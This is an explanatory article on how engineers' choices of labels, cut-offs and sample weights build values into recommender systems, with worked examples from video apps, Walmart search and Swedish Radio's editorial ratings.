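# How labels and weights in training data put values into recommender systems

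## How a recommender is trained and where values enter

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for a particular person, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill the main feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, and they arrange the goods in online shops and the stories on many news sites. Most of them learn from records of what people did with earlier recommendations. Engineers and managers define success for these systems by choosing which behaviour counts as a good outcome and how much weight each recorded case gets. Their choices affect what millions of people see, whether or not anyone thought of them as judgements about what is valuable.

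### From catalogue to log

A hypothetical short-video app has ten million videos. Its pipeline follows the stages that Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation removes videos that break the rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough procedure called candidate generation narrows the remaining videos to about 500 that might suit the user. A larger model scores each candidate, and the app sorts the candidates by score. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order so that one creator or topic does not fill the screen.

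The score is supposed to capture the value of showing an item to a particular user in a particular context, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). Nobody can measure that value directly, so the app estimates it from behaviour. Each time it shows an item, it logs what the user does next, such as how many seconds they watch and whether they swipe away, like the item or report it. Most of the log is implicit feedback, which is behaviour the app records without asking the user. Such feedback is plentiful but weak. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) claims only that if someone watches a video, it matches their taste to some degree.

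### From log to model

Before a model can learn from the raw log, engineers must write a labelling function, a rule that turns each logged showing into a label. The label is a number that serves as the right answer for a training example. In this app, the label is 1 if the user watched to the end and 0 otherwise. Each example pairs its label with what the app knew before the showing, such as the user's history, the video's length and the time of day. Engineers can also attach a sample weight, a factor that makes one example count more or less than another.

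The model takes the information from before the showing and returns a prediction, here the chance that this user will finish this video. A loss is a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels, and training means adjusting the model to make it as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{n} w_n \, \ell(\hat{y}_n, y_n)$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. For example *n*, ŷ is the prediction, *y* the label and *w* the sample weight, while ℓ is the penalty for a single miss. With the squared difference as the penalty, a prediction of 0.9 for a video that the user finished costs 0.01, and a prediction of 0.2 costs 0.64. Doubling an example's weight doubles its cost, so the fitted model moves closer to that label, if necessary at the expense of others. (Real losses usually add a term that discourages extreme values of θ.)

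In this way, the app predicts whether a user will finish, like, share or report an item. A rule called a value model then combines these predictions into one ranking score, usually as a weighted sum. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, X's feed uses a weighted sum, and its predicted outcomes include blocks, mutes and reports. The app ranks the candidates, shows the top ones, logs what happens and trains again.

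### Exposure and the feedback loop

The new log covers only what the app showed. Users can't give feedback on an item without exposure, which means that the app has shown it to them. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that a missing interaction doesn't necessarily mean dislike, because users see only a small portion of the items. The videos a user has never watched include both ones that would bore that user and ones the app should recommend. Rendle describes a common practice in which engineers label all of these videos 0 anyway, but give them a lower weight because they have less confidence in those labels.

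Retraining creates a feedback loop because recommendations shape the behaviour that becomes the next training data. Suppose an app has two lectures, and one viewer in five would finish each one. The app shows each lecture to ten people. By luck, four finish lecture A and one finishes lecture B, so the model predicts completion rates of 0.4 and 0.1, and the app now shows only A. After a thousand more showings, the estimate for A has fallen to about 0.2, which is correct. But that is still above 0.1, so the app keeps showing only A and never collects the data that would correct its estimate for B.

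Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, distinguish this loop, which runs through the model's training data, from one that runs through the user, whose preferences may change in response to the suggestions. A correction that works on a fixed data set can fail after several rounds of retraining, but researchers often test corrections without it. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model.

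### Why the log does not settle what counts as success

The rule "watched to the end" rests on a judgement about what is good for someone. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition from the design literature. They merged four earlier lists of values and risks with suggestions from a workshop of about 40 people, almost all based in the United States, to produce a list of about thirty values relevant to recommenders. The list includes entertainment, knowledge, mental health, privacy, freedom of expression and fairness. They do not present it as universal, and they stress that the values on it conflict. For example, entertaining videos may serve a user tonight, while informative ones may serve that user over a year. A recommender also affects creators, the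 platform and people who never open the app, and these parties differ in what they consider important. A company's revenue target fits the definition awkwardly, so "interest" is a better word for it.

A label nearly always measures a proxy for a value, a quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Video apps usually use watch time as a proxy for satisfaction, but it is a doubtful one. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about YouTube Shorts, points out that a long watch can come from enjoyment or passivity, and a short one from boredom, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. Raw watch time also depends heavily on a video's length, while using the share of the video watched can tilt the ranking toward short videos. A proxy can also be inaccurate for particular groups of users. Stray and colleagues note that if older users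 read more slowly, time spent on a page will overstate how satisfied they are.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that behavioural data would not reveal what people want, however well chosen or plentiful, even to a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. Their example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips and hopes that the host will not refill it. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side carries the user on to the next one with probability *p*; otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean happier users. If *p* is positive, a session can lengthen because the content has become more worthwhile or because it has become harder to put down, and the platform cannot tell which from session length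 alone. The model shows that inferring welfare from behaviour requires an assumption that does not come from the behavioural data. Because it is theoretical, it cannot show how often users regret real sessions.

More data of the same kind will not supply that assumption. A log ten times as large gives a better estimate of how many people finish a video, but no information on whether finishing is worth anything. Standard research practice tends to hide this gap. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain that their field treats behaviour as truth, and that models trained and tested on predicting the next click get credit for repeating past patterns.

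Asking users helps, but it also requires new decisions. Chang and colleagues treat watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers as noisy measurements of a hidden preference, which their model splits into consumption, active response, and whether the reaction was positive or negative. In live tests, the system raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent. Its engineers still had to choose which parts should enter the ranking score, and that choice did not come from the logged data. They sensibly left out active response, reasoning that a tendency to react is not evidence of liking when the reaction could be positive or negative.

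Such choices have measurable effects. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, compares two definitions of reward, the quantity that replaces the label when a system learns by trial and error. One definition combined several objectives. The other, based mainly on play time, gave +1 to a view whose play time was in the top quarter after adjustment for the video's length, −1 to a dislike and 0 to everything else. Compared with the company's previous system, the combined reward raised comments on the main app by 15.5 per cent, while the play-time reward raised them by 0.9 per cent. Time spent in the app rose slightly more under the play-time reward, by 0.30 per cent against 0.27 per cent. The two versions also drew their training samples from different sources, so the reward may not account for the whole difference, though the engineers conclude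 that different reward definitions lead to different model preferences.

### Three places for the decision

A decision about what counts as success can enter through the label, the sample weight, or the weight on a prediction at ranking time. For example, the invented app might have two videos, a 20-second clip and a ten-minute lecture, and show each to 100 people. Sixty finish the clip and two like it. Seventy watch at least a minute of the lecture, 20 finish it and ten like it. The example assumes a model flexible enough to fit each video separately, so with the squared penalty, its prediction for a video is the weighted average of that video's labels.

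| Decision | Clip | Lecture | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 for finishing, all weights equal | 0.60 | 0.20 | Clip |
| Label 1 for watching at least a minute | 0.00 | 0.70 | Lecture |
| Label 1 for finishing; finished views of long videos weigh 8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Lecture |
| Label 1 for finishing; score = chance of finishing + 10 × chance of a like | 0.80 | 1.20 | Lecture |

Every row uses the same log. Changing the label changes what the model is trained to predict. Changing the sample weights keeps the same target but distorts the estimate, so 0.67 is no longer any user's chance of finishing the lecture. A weight applied at ranking time changes only how much each prediction counts toward the ranking, so the operator can adjust it in an afternoon without retraining the model. In a real model, which shares its parameters across videos and users, extra sample weight on lectures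 would also shift predictions for similar videos.

Stray and colleagues locate a recommender's values in the information it uses, the responses it predicts and the way it combines them. Sample weights also carry values. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), a paper on a recommender that generates its suggestions directly, describes a training loss with a "behavior value" for each type of interaction. The operator therefore decides how much each type counts relative to the others before the model has learned anything. Leaving all the weights equal is also a decision. In *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), Shao, Yu and colleagues at Kuaishou argue that equal weights let easy cases, where clicks, watch time and likes all agree, dominate training, while videos with conflicting signals are neglected. They give the conflicting cases more weight.

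Public descriptions seldom show where in the system an operator applies a weight. TikTok (2023) told users that finishing a longer video would receive "greater weight" than a weak indicator, such as the viewer and creator living in the same country. This could be a sample weight, a ranking weight or something else.

### Steering, side effects and bias

Any of these decisions can tilt recommendations toward some videos, and operators differ in whether they intend the tilt. Deliberate steering is a change in recommendations that the operator makes on purpose to serve some value or interest. The owner of the invented app would be steering deliberately if it doubled the weight of every finished episode of its own studio's series to help the series succeed. Doing the same for science lessons would also be deliberate steering.

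A foreseen side effect is a tilt that the operator did not intend but knew about and left in place. Suppose a team uses "watched to the end" as its label because it wants satisfied viewers. A trial shows that total viewing rises but documentaries lose a third of their exposure. Nobody wanted that loss, but the team launches anyway.

Incidental bias is a systematic tilt that nobody intended. Suppose the app's player on older phones often fails to report that a video has ended. Those finished views are then labeled 0 in the training data, and videos in the languages that owners of those phones speak rank lower. If an engineer discovers the fault and the company decides it is not worth fixing, the same tilt becomes a foreseen side effect, even though the code has not changed.

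Operators describe both intended and unintended tilts in their recommenders. TikTok calls it "intentional" that its feed sometimes includes videos outside a user's expressed interests, which steers users toward variety, and it concedes that recommendation engines can "inadvertently" narrow what a person sees. When Kuaishou's engineers sent all the requests of a small test group to OneRec-V2, likes, comments and shares rose, but views of newly uploaded videos with little history fell by 44.7 per cent on the main app and 36.7 per cent on its lighter version. Their report lists the fall among "important ecosystem-level considerations", and nothing in it suggests that anyone intended it. Now that Kuaishou has measured the fall, the loss to new videos is a foreseen side effect if the company runs the system that way without a correction.

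## Turning behaviour into labels

An entry in a short-video app's log might record that a user watched 47 seconds of a video and did not like, share or report it. Whoever writes the labelling function decides whether that counts as a success. Since 2022, engineers at large video apps and shops have published many such functions, and two of them can give the same behaviour opposite labels.

### Successes, cut-offs and failures

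On a page of links, a click is an obvious measure of success because the user has to pick something. In a feed that plays each video automatically, click-through rate is a misleading proxy for satisfaction, according to *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026). Watch time is available every time a video is shown, but it clusters around quick skips, partial views, complete plays and replays. Turning it into a label of 0 or 1 requires a cut-off somewhere among these.

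*Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Kuaishou, defines an "effective view" as one at least as long as the median view in the training data, and a "long view" as one that reaches the 75th percentile. Percentile cut-offs like these set in advance what share of views count as successes. If every video became duller, people would watch less and the median would fall, but about half of all views would still count as effective. With a fixed cut-off of 30 seconds, fewer views would count, but a ten-second video could pass only if it was replayed.

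A model trained on pairs learns which of two items got the better feedback, so nobody has to pick a threshold for positive labels, as *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out. Someone still has to choose the feedback score that decides which item did better.

Failures are harder to define than successes, even when the user has seen the item. The lack of a like or a survey answer can have many explanations. Chang and colleagues mark which types of feedback are valid for each showing of a YouTube Short and leave the others out of the loss, so that a missing answer does not count as a negative one.

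### Walmart's exchange rates

A composite label adds up several behaviours in one number. Walmart's comes from product search, where the customer types a query, but the labelling problem is the same as in a recommender. Lin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart*, label each pair of query *i* and product *j* with

$$S_{ij} = 0.001 \cdot \text{impressions} + 0.01 \cdot \text{clicks} + 0.1 \cdot \text{add-to-carts} + \text{orders}$$

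The formula gives one order the same weight as ten additions to a cart, 100 clicks or 1,000 impressions, where an impression is one showing of the product. Walmart's previous label could not properly separate products that customers bought from those they only clicked, and the new weights increase the difference between them. The small positive weight for impressions distinguishes products that customers saw from the negative examples, which get 0. Lin and colleagues do not derive the weights from data.

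Because the formula adds up counts, exposure alone can raise a label. Suppose Walmart shows one lamp 5,000 times and gets 100 clicks, five cart additions and one order. Its label is 5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 7.5. A second lamp, shown 500 times, gets 50 clicks, ten cart additions and four orders, so its label is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 4 = 6. The second lamp gets the lower label even though it sells 40 times as often per showing.

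Walmart also lowers some of the labels that customers' behaviour would produce and raises others. Some people who searched for terracotta plant pots bought a clay saucer, perhaps because it was cheap. Lin and colleagues regard such purchases as noise, so they cap labels using a model they trained on human judgements of whether a product matches a query. If the predicted chance of an exact match is below 0.3, the label can be no higher than 0.01, the value of one click. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the cap is 0.1. The caps lowered about a third of all labels in the training data, nearly all of them to 0.01. A product of the right type whose title contains at least half the words of the query can receive a label between 1 and 2, equivalent to one or two orders, even if nobody has bought it. The customers who bought the saucer presumably wanted it, but Walmart has decided that search results should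 match the words of the search even when sales favour other products.

With the new exchange rates, the system's top 20 results contained 51 per cent more of the products customers had bought than they did with the old label. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label is dominated by orders and the test counts orders. In a live test, a model that combined the new rates with better negative examples and training on misspelled queries raised revenue by 0.31 per cent, but that figure does not show how much the labels contributed.

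### A clip and a documentary

Suppose a user of the short-video app watches 18 seconds of a 20-second clip and 90 seconds of a ten-minute documentary. The log holds ten views of videos of each length, including this user's:

- **20-second videos:** 2, 3, 6, 12, 18, 19, 20, 20, 20 and 20 seconds
- **Ten-minute videos:** 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40, 90, 200 and 600 seconds

| Labelling rule | Clip | Documentary | Better label |
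|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 18 | 90 | Documentary |
| Share of the video watched | 90% | 15% | Clip |
| Watched to the end | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Distance from the average for that length, in standard deviations | +0.56 | −0.06 | Clip |
| Percentile among views of that length | 0.50 | 0.80 | Documentary |

If the label is the number of seconds watched, a good video is one that takes up a lot of someone's time. If the label is the share watched, a good video is one that people watch most of, and its maker can improve the label by shortening the video. Under the completion rule, watching 18 seconds of the clip is as bad as watching one second.

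The last two rules disagree here, although both define a good video as one that people watch for longer than others of its length. A single viewer who watched all ten minutes raises the average for long videos to 101 seconds, so 90 seconds falls just below it. The percentile depends only on how many views were no longer than this one, and for 90 seconds that is eight out of ten.

Percentiles can also give the clip the higher label. If the views of ten-minute videos had lasted 30, 60, 80, 90, 120, 200, 300, 400, 600 and 600 seconds, the documentary's label would drop to 0.40, below the clip's 0.50, even though this user's behaviour would be the same. Under the last two rules, a person's label depends on what other people did.

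### Duration bias and who pays for it

Duration bias is the tendency of watch-time labels to favour some videos because of their length rather than the viewer's interest. Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022) measured it in *DVR*, using data on videos of up to 60 seconds from WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service. They trained seven standard models to predict watch time and compared them with a trivial recommender that always puts the longest videos first. For most of the models, the total watch time of the top recommendations was within about 2 per cent of the trivial recommender's. The models also exaggerated the link between length and watch time in their training data, predicting too much watch time for long videos and too little for short ones.

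Makers of short videos lose most of their audience this way. Zheng and colleagues split the makers into two halves by the average length of their uploads, and the half with longer videos received more than 80 per cent of recommendations. With two of the models, 60-second videos made up 52 and 56 per cent of recommendations, while videos under 20 seconds made up less than 1.5 per cent. Viewers are also worse off, because many of the recommended long videos bore them within two seconds. The operator may not gain either, since these apps place advertisements between videos rather than inside them.

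The tilt can grow over time. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, show that exposure on Kuaishou shifted progressively toward long videos over 11 months. They attribute the shift to the platform's goal of maximising watch time and say the feedback loop amplified it. They don't suggest that anyone wanted longer videos for their own sake, so the shift began as incidental bias.

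Switching to the share watched only turns the bias around, because people finish short videos more easily.

### Comparing videos of similar length

Zheng and colleagues' solution is a label called watch-time gain, the fourth rule in the table. They sort videos into groups one second wide and compute

$$\text{WTG} = \frac{w - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

where *w* is the watch time of one view, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of watch time in the video's length group *b*. They also remove length from the model's inputs. Because other inputs, such as the video's category, can still give length away, they add a second model that tries to guess the length from the predicted gain. The recommender's loss falls when that guess is wrong, which pushes it toward predictions that carry no information about length.

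When the two models above were trained on watch-time gain, the share of recommendations going to 60-second videos fell to between 18 and 19 per cent, and the share going to videos under 20 seconds rose to about 9 per cent. In most cases the full method more than tripled the average gain of the top ten recommendations, but the method's inventors also devised that measure. The number of recommended videos that users abandoned within two seconds is a more independent check. With the simplest of the seven models, it fell by 7 per cent on the WeChat data and 10 per cent on the Kuaishou data. Zheng and colleagues ran no live test.

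They describe the original distribution as unfair to makers of short videos. It does look lopsided, but their figures cannot show what share short videos deserve. Watch-time gain averages zero in every length group, so the label treats short and long videos as equally good on average. If the 60-second videos on WeChat were better, this label would not reflect that.

Zhan and colleagues use percentiles instead. They divide the log into 30 groups of equal size by video length, label each view with its percentile within the group, and train one model on all the groups. Before ranking, they turn each predicted percentile back into seconds:

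$$y = F_k(w), \qquad \hat{w} = F_k^{-1}(\hat{y})$$

Here *F* is the share of views in length group *k* that lasted no longer than *w* seconds. The second step strongly favours makers of long videos. With the ten views in the example, a ten-minute video with a predicted percentile of 0.6 comes out at 30 seconds and ranks above every 20-second clip, even one at the top of its group. Zhan and colleagues intend this, because they regard the extra time people spend on long videos as a natural effect worth keeping. They want to remove only the influence of length on which videos the system shows. Their method makes watch-time predictions more accurate, but the system still ranks videos by watch time.

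In a 24-hour live test on Kuaishou, total watch time was 0.75 per cent higher than with a model that directly predicted seconds watched. A typical improvement there is about 0.1 per cent. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

A year later, Zhang and colleagues moved the whole correction into the labels, so that any existing model could use them. For videos of the same length, they sort the views by watch time and cut them into *N* groups that hold shares *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on of the data. A view in group *n* gets the label

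$$y = q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n$$

With 300 groups of equal size, the first three seconds of watching were split into 41 labels, as many as the span from 40 to 90 seconds. Training would have given as much weight to separating a one-second skip from a two-second skip as to separating a short view from a long one. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the groups for short views larger, which builds in a judgement that differences between skips hardly matter. They also apply the effective-view and long-view cut-offs separately within each video length, among views of similar videos, and among views by similar users, so that unpopular videos and inactive users can also get positive labels.

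They tested versions of these labels for five days on two Kuaishou channels. The baseline was an older method from YouTube that uses watch time as a sample weight. On one channel, watch time changed as follows:

| Labels | Change in watch time |
|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues' percentiles | +0.27% |
| New percentiles, ignoring length | +0.69% |
| New percentiles within each length | +1.05% |
| The same, plus long-view labels (75th percentile) | +1.55% |
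| The same, plus effective-view labels (median) | +2.23% |

Correcting for length added about 0.35 percentage points. Choosing the median rather than the 75th percentile as the cut-off made a difference of almost 0.7 points, so this apparently minor choice mattered more than the correction that motivated the work. The same was true in the other channel. All these gains are in watch time, the proxy whose faults prompted the changes, so they are not evidence that viewers were more satisfied.

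### What a correction removes

Later work corrects for more than a video's length. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) compares each view with other views of the same video, or with the same user's views of videos of similar length. A video's length, topic, creator and popularity are the same for everyone who watches it, so comparing its viewers with one another removes the influence of all four.

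It also removes differences in quality between videos. If no two views tie, the average label of every video is exactly one half, so a lesson that most people watch for two minutes has the same average as one they leave after ten seconds. The label shows only whether a person watched longer than the video's other viewers, which suits an operator who wants to match people with their particular tastes. An operator who believes that some videos are better than others would not call the difference in watch time between the two lessons a bias. In live tests, the version based on each video's own viewers raised watch time by only 0.06 per cent. Combining it with the user-based version raised watch time by 0.32 per cent and the number of finished videos by 1.1 per cent.

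In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue that the earlier corrections wrongly treat all completed views as equally strong signs of interest. In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, people who finished a video were more likely to like or forward it if it was longer. Of two people who finish the same 30-second video, one may have had enough while the other would have watched for two minutes. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate how long each user would have watched if the video had been long enough. An unfinished view shows that time, but a finished one gives only a lower limit, so for finished views their loss doesn't penalise the model for predicting more than the video's length.

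This matters most where many views are complete, as 45.5 per cent were in the WeChat data. On that data, watch-time gain and Zhan and colleagues' percentiles both predicted watch-time order less well than raw watch time did with one type of model, but did better with another. Zhao and colleagues' own solution assumes that people stop watching when another second would no longer be enjoyable enough to be worth watching. That assumption fails for viewers who can't stop, like the party guest who keeps eating potato chips. For them, a longer desired watch time could mean a stronger compulsion.

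Chang and colleagues correct for video length, a user's general habits and the circumstances of the session together. One part of their YouTube model predicts each response from these factors alone, and another accounts for what is left over. The model became better at predicting completion for videos longer than a minute and worse for shorter ones. They interpret this as a sign that it captures genuine preference instead of relying on people's tendency to finish short videos. That is plausible, but the completion figures alone cannot establish it, because a model that was just bad at predicting short videos would show the same decline.

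### LabelCraft

People wrote all these rules by deciding what watch time should mean. In *LabelCraft*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let a second model learn the rule instead. They argue that handwritten rules take effort and may work against the platform's goals, and cite a fall in shares in Zhan and colleagues' live test. That fall is weak evidence because it was 0.86 per cent, within the test's margin of error of about 1.2 per cent, but the method doesn't depend on it.

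The labelling model *g*, with adjustable numbers φ, takes everything in a log entry, including watch time, likes, comments, follows and the video's length, and returns a label between 0 and 1. The recommender *f*, with adjustable numbers θ, learns to predict that label from what the app knew before the showing. No correct labels exist to train *g* on. Bai and colleagues judge it by the recommender that results:

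$$\max_{\phi} \; M(f_{\theta^*}; D_v) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(f_\theta, g_\phi; D)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the recommender fits the labels on the training data *D*. The left-hand part searches for the labels whose recommender scores highest on *M*, the platform's objectives, on separate data *D*ᵥ. Solving this directly would require training a complete recommender for every small change to the labelling model. Instead, the method repeats three cheap steps, where η₁ and η₂ set the step sizes:

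1. Take one trial step with the recommender, using the current labels: $\theta' = \theta - \eta_1 \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta, g_\phi; D)$.
2. Measure the trial recommender on the separate data, and adjust the labelling model in the direction that would have improved the result: $\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta_2 \nabla_\phi M(f_{\theta'}; D_v)$.
3. Discard the trial step, create new labels and update the real recommender: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_1 \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta, g_\phi; D)$.

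Suppose a higher label for the 90-second documentary view would move similar documentaries into users' top ten, and this would raise *M*. The second step then changes φ so that such views get higher labels. (An item is either in the top ten or not, which gives the method no gradual slope to follow, so Bai and colleagues use a smooth approximation.)

The score *M* combines three objectives, each computed on a user's top ten videos and averaged over users. The first is total watch time, and the second is the number of videos that received at least one like, comment or follow. The third is meant to represent retention, whether people return to the app. The method cannot compute retention directly from a recommended list, so Bai and colleagues substitute diversity, which earlier work links to retention. They measure diversity by the standard deviation of video length, so ten football videos of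 very different lengths would count as a diverse list. (Their printed formula has an exponent of −1/2, which would reward similar lengths, but in both the text and the evaluation a larger spread is better.)

After scaling the objectives to similar ranges, the method gives more weight to whichever is lowest:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{-\tau M_i}}{e^{-\tau M_1} + e^{-\tau M_2} + e^{-\tau M_3}}$$

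If the objectives are at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 and τ is 0.5, their weights are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.38. A larger τ would give the lagging objective more weight.

The tests used logs from 989 Kuaishou users and about 15,000 WeChat users. In the Kuaishou results for the top ten, watch time and feedback are relative to the best possible ordering, which would score 1.

| Labels | Watch time | Spread of length | Explicit feedback |
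|---|---|---|---|
| Raw watch time | 0.294 | 113 | 0.799 |
| Watch-time gain | 0.281 | 135 | 0.787 |
| Likes, comments and follows | 0.256 | 113 | 0.810 |
| LabelCraft | 0.300 | 137 | 0.817 |
| LabelCraft without the watch-time objective | 0.279 | 112 | 0.800 |
| LabelCraft without the feedback objective | 0.311 | 131 | 0.796 |
| LabelCraft without the length objective | 0.329 | 128 | 0.798 |

LabelCraft beat every rival on all three measures for both Kuaishou and WeChat. On Kuaishou, its lead over the best rival on each measure was only about 1 or 2 per cent. The tests reordered videos that users had already encountered. There was no live trial, and nobody measured whether users came back. The objectives used to train the labelling model also closely resemble the measures used to evaluate it.

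### Where the judgement went

With LabelCraft, engineers decide what makes a good list of ten videos for the platform, rather than whether 90 seconds of a documentary is better than 18 seconds of a clip. One such decision is whether to include the length objective. The last row of the table shows that dropping it raised watch time by almost 10 per cent, so including it means giving up that watch time for more varied lengths and more explicit feedback. Engineers also decide the value of τ and whether a video with a single like should count as much as one with a like, a comment and a follow, as it does in LabelCraft.

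These decisions are fewer than in a handwritten rule, but their effects on any particular view are harder to see. Anyone can read Walmart's formula and work out how much a click counts. In LabelCraft, how much each behaviour counts depends on the parameters of a neural network, which change whenever it is retrained. Bai and colleagues suggest that the method can produce unbiased labels if the platform's objective is unbiased, which leaves the hardest part to whoever writes the objective. Their objective contains usage time, engagement and a stand-in for retention, but no separate term for whether people were glad they watched. The method could also optimise for such a term if the operator had suitable data, such as questionnaire answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes these answers as sparse but a more direct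 reflection of satisfaction.

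## Labels given by users, editors and language models

Logs of behaviour cannot show whether a viewer was glad to have watched a video, so apps can ask their users directly. Publishers can also have editors rate each story, and engineers can give a language model a list of values and have it rate posts. These labels depend on who the judges are and what question they are asked. They also depend on how far the operator extends the judgements to items nobody has judged, because people have time to judge only a small part of what a large app shows.

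### One answer per 10,000 views

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes EASQ, a method that engineers at Kuaishou use to train a video ranker on questionnaire answers. A small box under the playing video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The box appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2 per cent of the boxes, which gives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

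If the engineers simply added these answers to the training data, the behavioural examples would drown them out. Giving each answer an enormous weight could make the model unstable, since it updates continuously as new data arrive. EASQ therefore gives the answers some adjustable numbers of their own. The ranker turns what it knows about a user and a video, *x*, into an internal summary *h* = *W*₀*x*. EASQ adds a second summary, *h*ₛ = *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than *W*₀. (This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.) Two parts of the model then use both summaries:

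$$\text{behaviour part: } h + [h_s] \qquad\qquad \text{satisfaction part: } [h] + h_s$$

Square brackets mark a quantity that training treats as fixed. The behaviour part learns from watch time, likes and similar signals, and it can use the second summary but cannot change it. The satisfaction part learns only from the answers and cannot change the main model. Both parts train on pairs of videos, with a loss that falls as the preferred video's score rises above the other's.

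A third loss carries the answers over into the ranker. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two outputs. For a video *a* with a better answer than video *b*, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{\hat{y}_a}{\hat{y}_b} - \log\frac{\hat{s}_a}{\hat{s}_b}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where ŷ is the ranker's score and ŝ the satisfaction part's. Suppose a viewer was satisfied with a documentary and dissatisfied with a prank clip. The ranker scores both at 0.5, while the satisfaction part gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.76, and it drops to 0.69 if the ranker moves to 0.8 and 0.2 as well. This loss changes only the ranker, and it pushes a little harder where the satisfaction part separates the two videos more clearly than the ranker does. The app orders videos by ŷ alone.

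The total loss is the sum of the three losses, with one weight on the satisfaction part's loss and another on the loss that carries the answers over. The second weight partly determines how much a stated judgement counts relative to behaviour. Raising it improved the ranking of test videos up to a point, after which the ranking got worse.

For seven days, the engineers compared EASQ with their existing ranker in two parts of the app, using 5.1 per cent of the main traffic.

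| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Forwarded videos | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and watch time rose together, so the company did not have to choose between them. The engineers take the extra time in the app as a sign of lasting value to users, but a week is too short to establish that. They also show that satisfied viewers respond to a video more than they usually do, and dissatisfied viewers less, which is good evidence that people don't answer the questionnaire at random. But the answers are useful because they sometimes contradict behaviour, as when someone regrets a long watch, and the paper does not report how often answers and behaviour disagree.

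It also does not report who answers. The box appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so a viewer who swipes away from a long video after three seconds is never asked. The answers therefore miss some of the clearest rejections. Among viewers who see the box, satisfied ones may be more willing to respond. If 500 satisfied and 500 dissatisfied viewers see it, and 3 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second respond, the app receives 15 satisfied answers and five dissatisfied ones, so 75 per cent of the answers are positive even though only half the viewers were satisfied.

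A standard remedy, inverse propensity weighting, divides each answer by the chance that such a person would respond. In the example, 15 / 0.03 and 5 / 0.01 both give 500, which restores the even split. An operator has to estimate those chances without knowing how the viewers who didn't respond felt. The EASQ paper mentions this remedy in its review of earlier work but doesn't use such weights in its own losses. Its live results have the same limitation, because the satisfaction figures come from people who chose to respond.

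### Swedish Radio's editors

Sparse answers are less of a problem for a publisher with a small catalogue. Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, produces about 360 news clips a day, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024). An editor rates every one of them before publication. Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, explains the system, whose development he helped to lead. Editors rate each clip on three scales:

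- **Magnitude:** light, standard, large or extraordinary.
- **Public-service value:** whether the story covers a neglected area, includes the voices of people affected, comes from reporting on location, conveys strong emotions, tells its story well in sound, or grew out of contact with listeners.
- **Life span:** short for traffic news or sport, long for an investigation, and otherwise standard.

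The system turns these ratings into a score and sorts playlists and web pages by it. The score starts falling as soon as the clip is out. Zachrison gives no point values for the separate ratings, but in his example, an important story with high public-service value and a standard life span might start at 25 points and lead the page. A couple of hours later, a new story with average ratings will overtake it. In this first version, the system did not learn from what listeners did. *Spellistejournalistik*, a dissertation on the broadcaster's playlists, contrasts this with commercial media, most of which rely heavily on audience data to automate their news.

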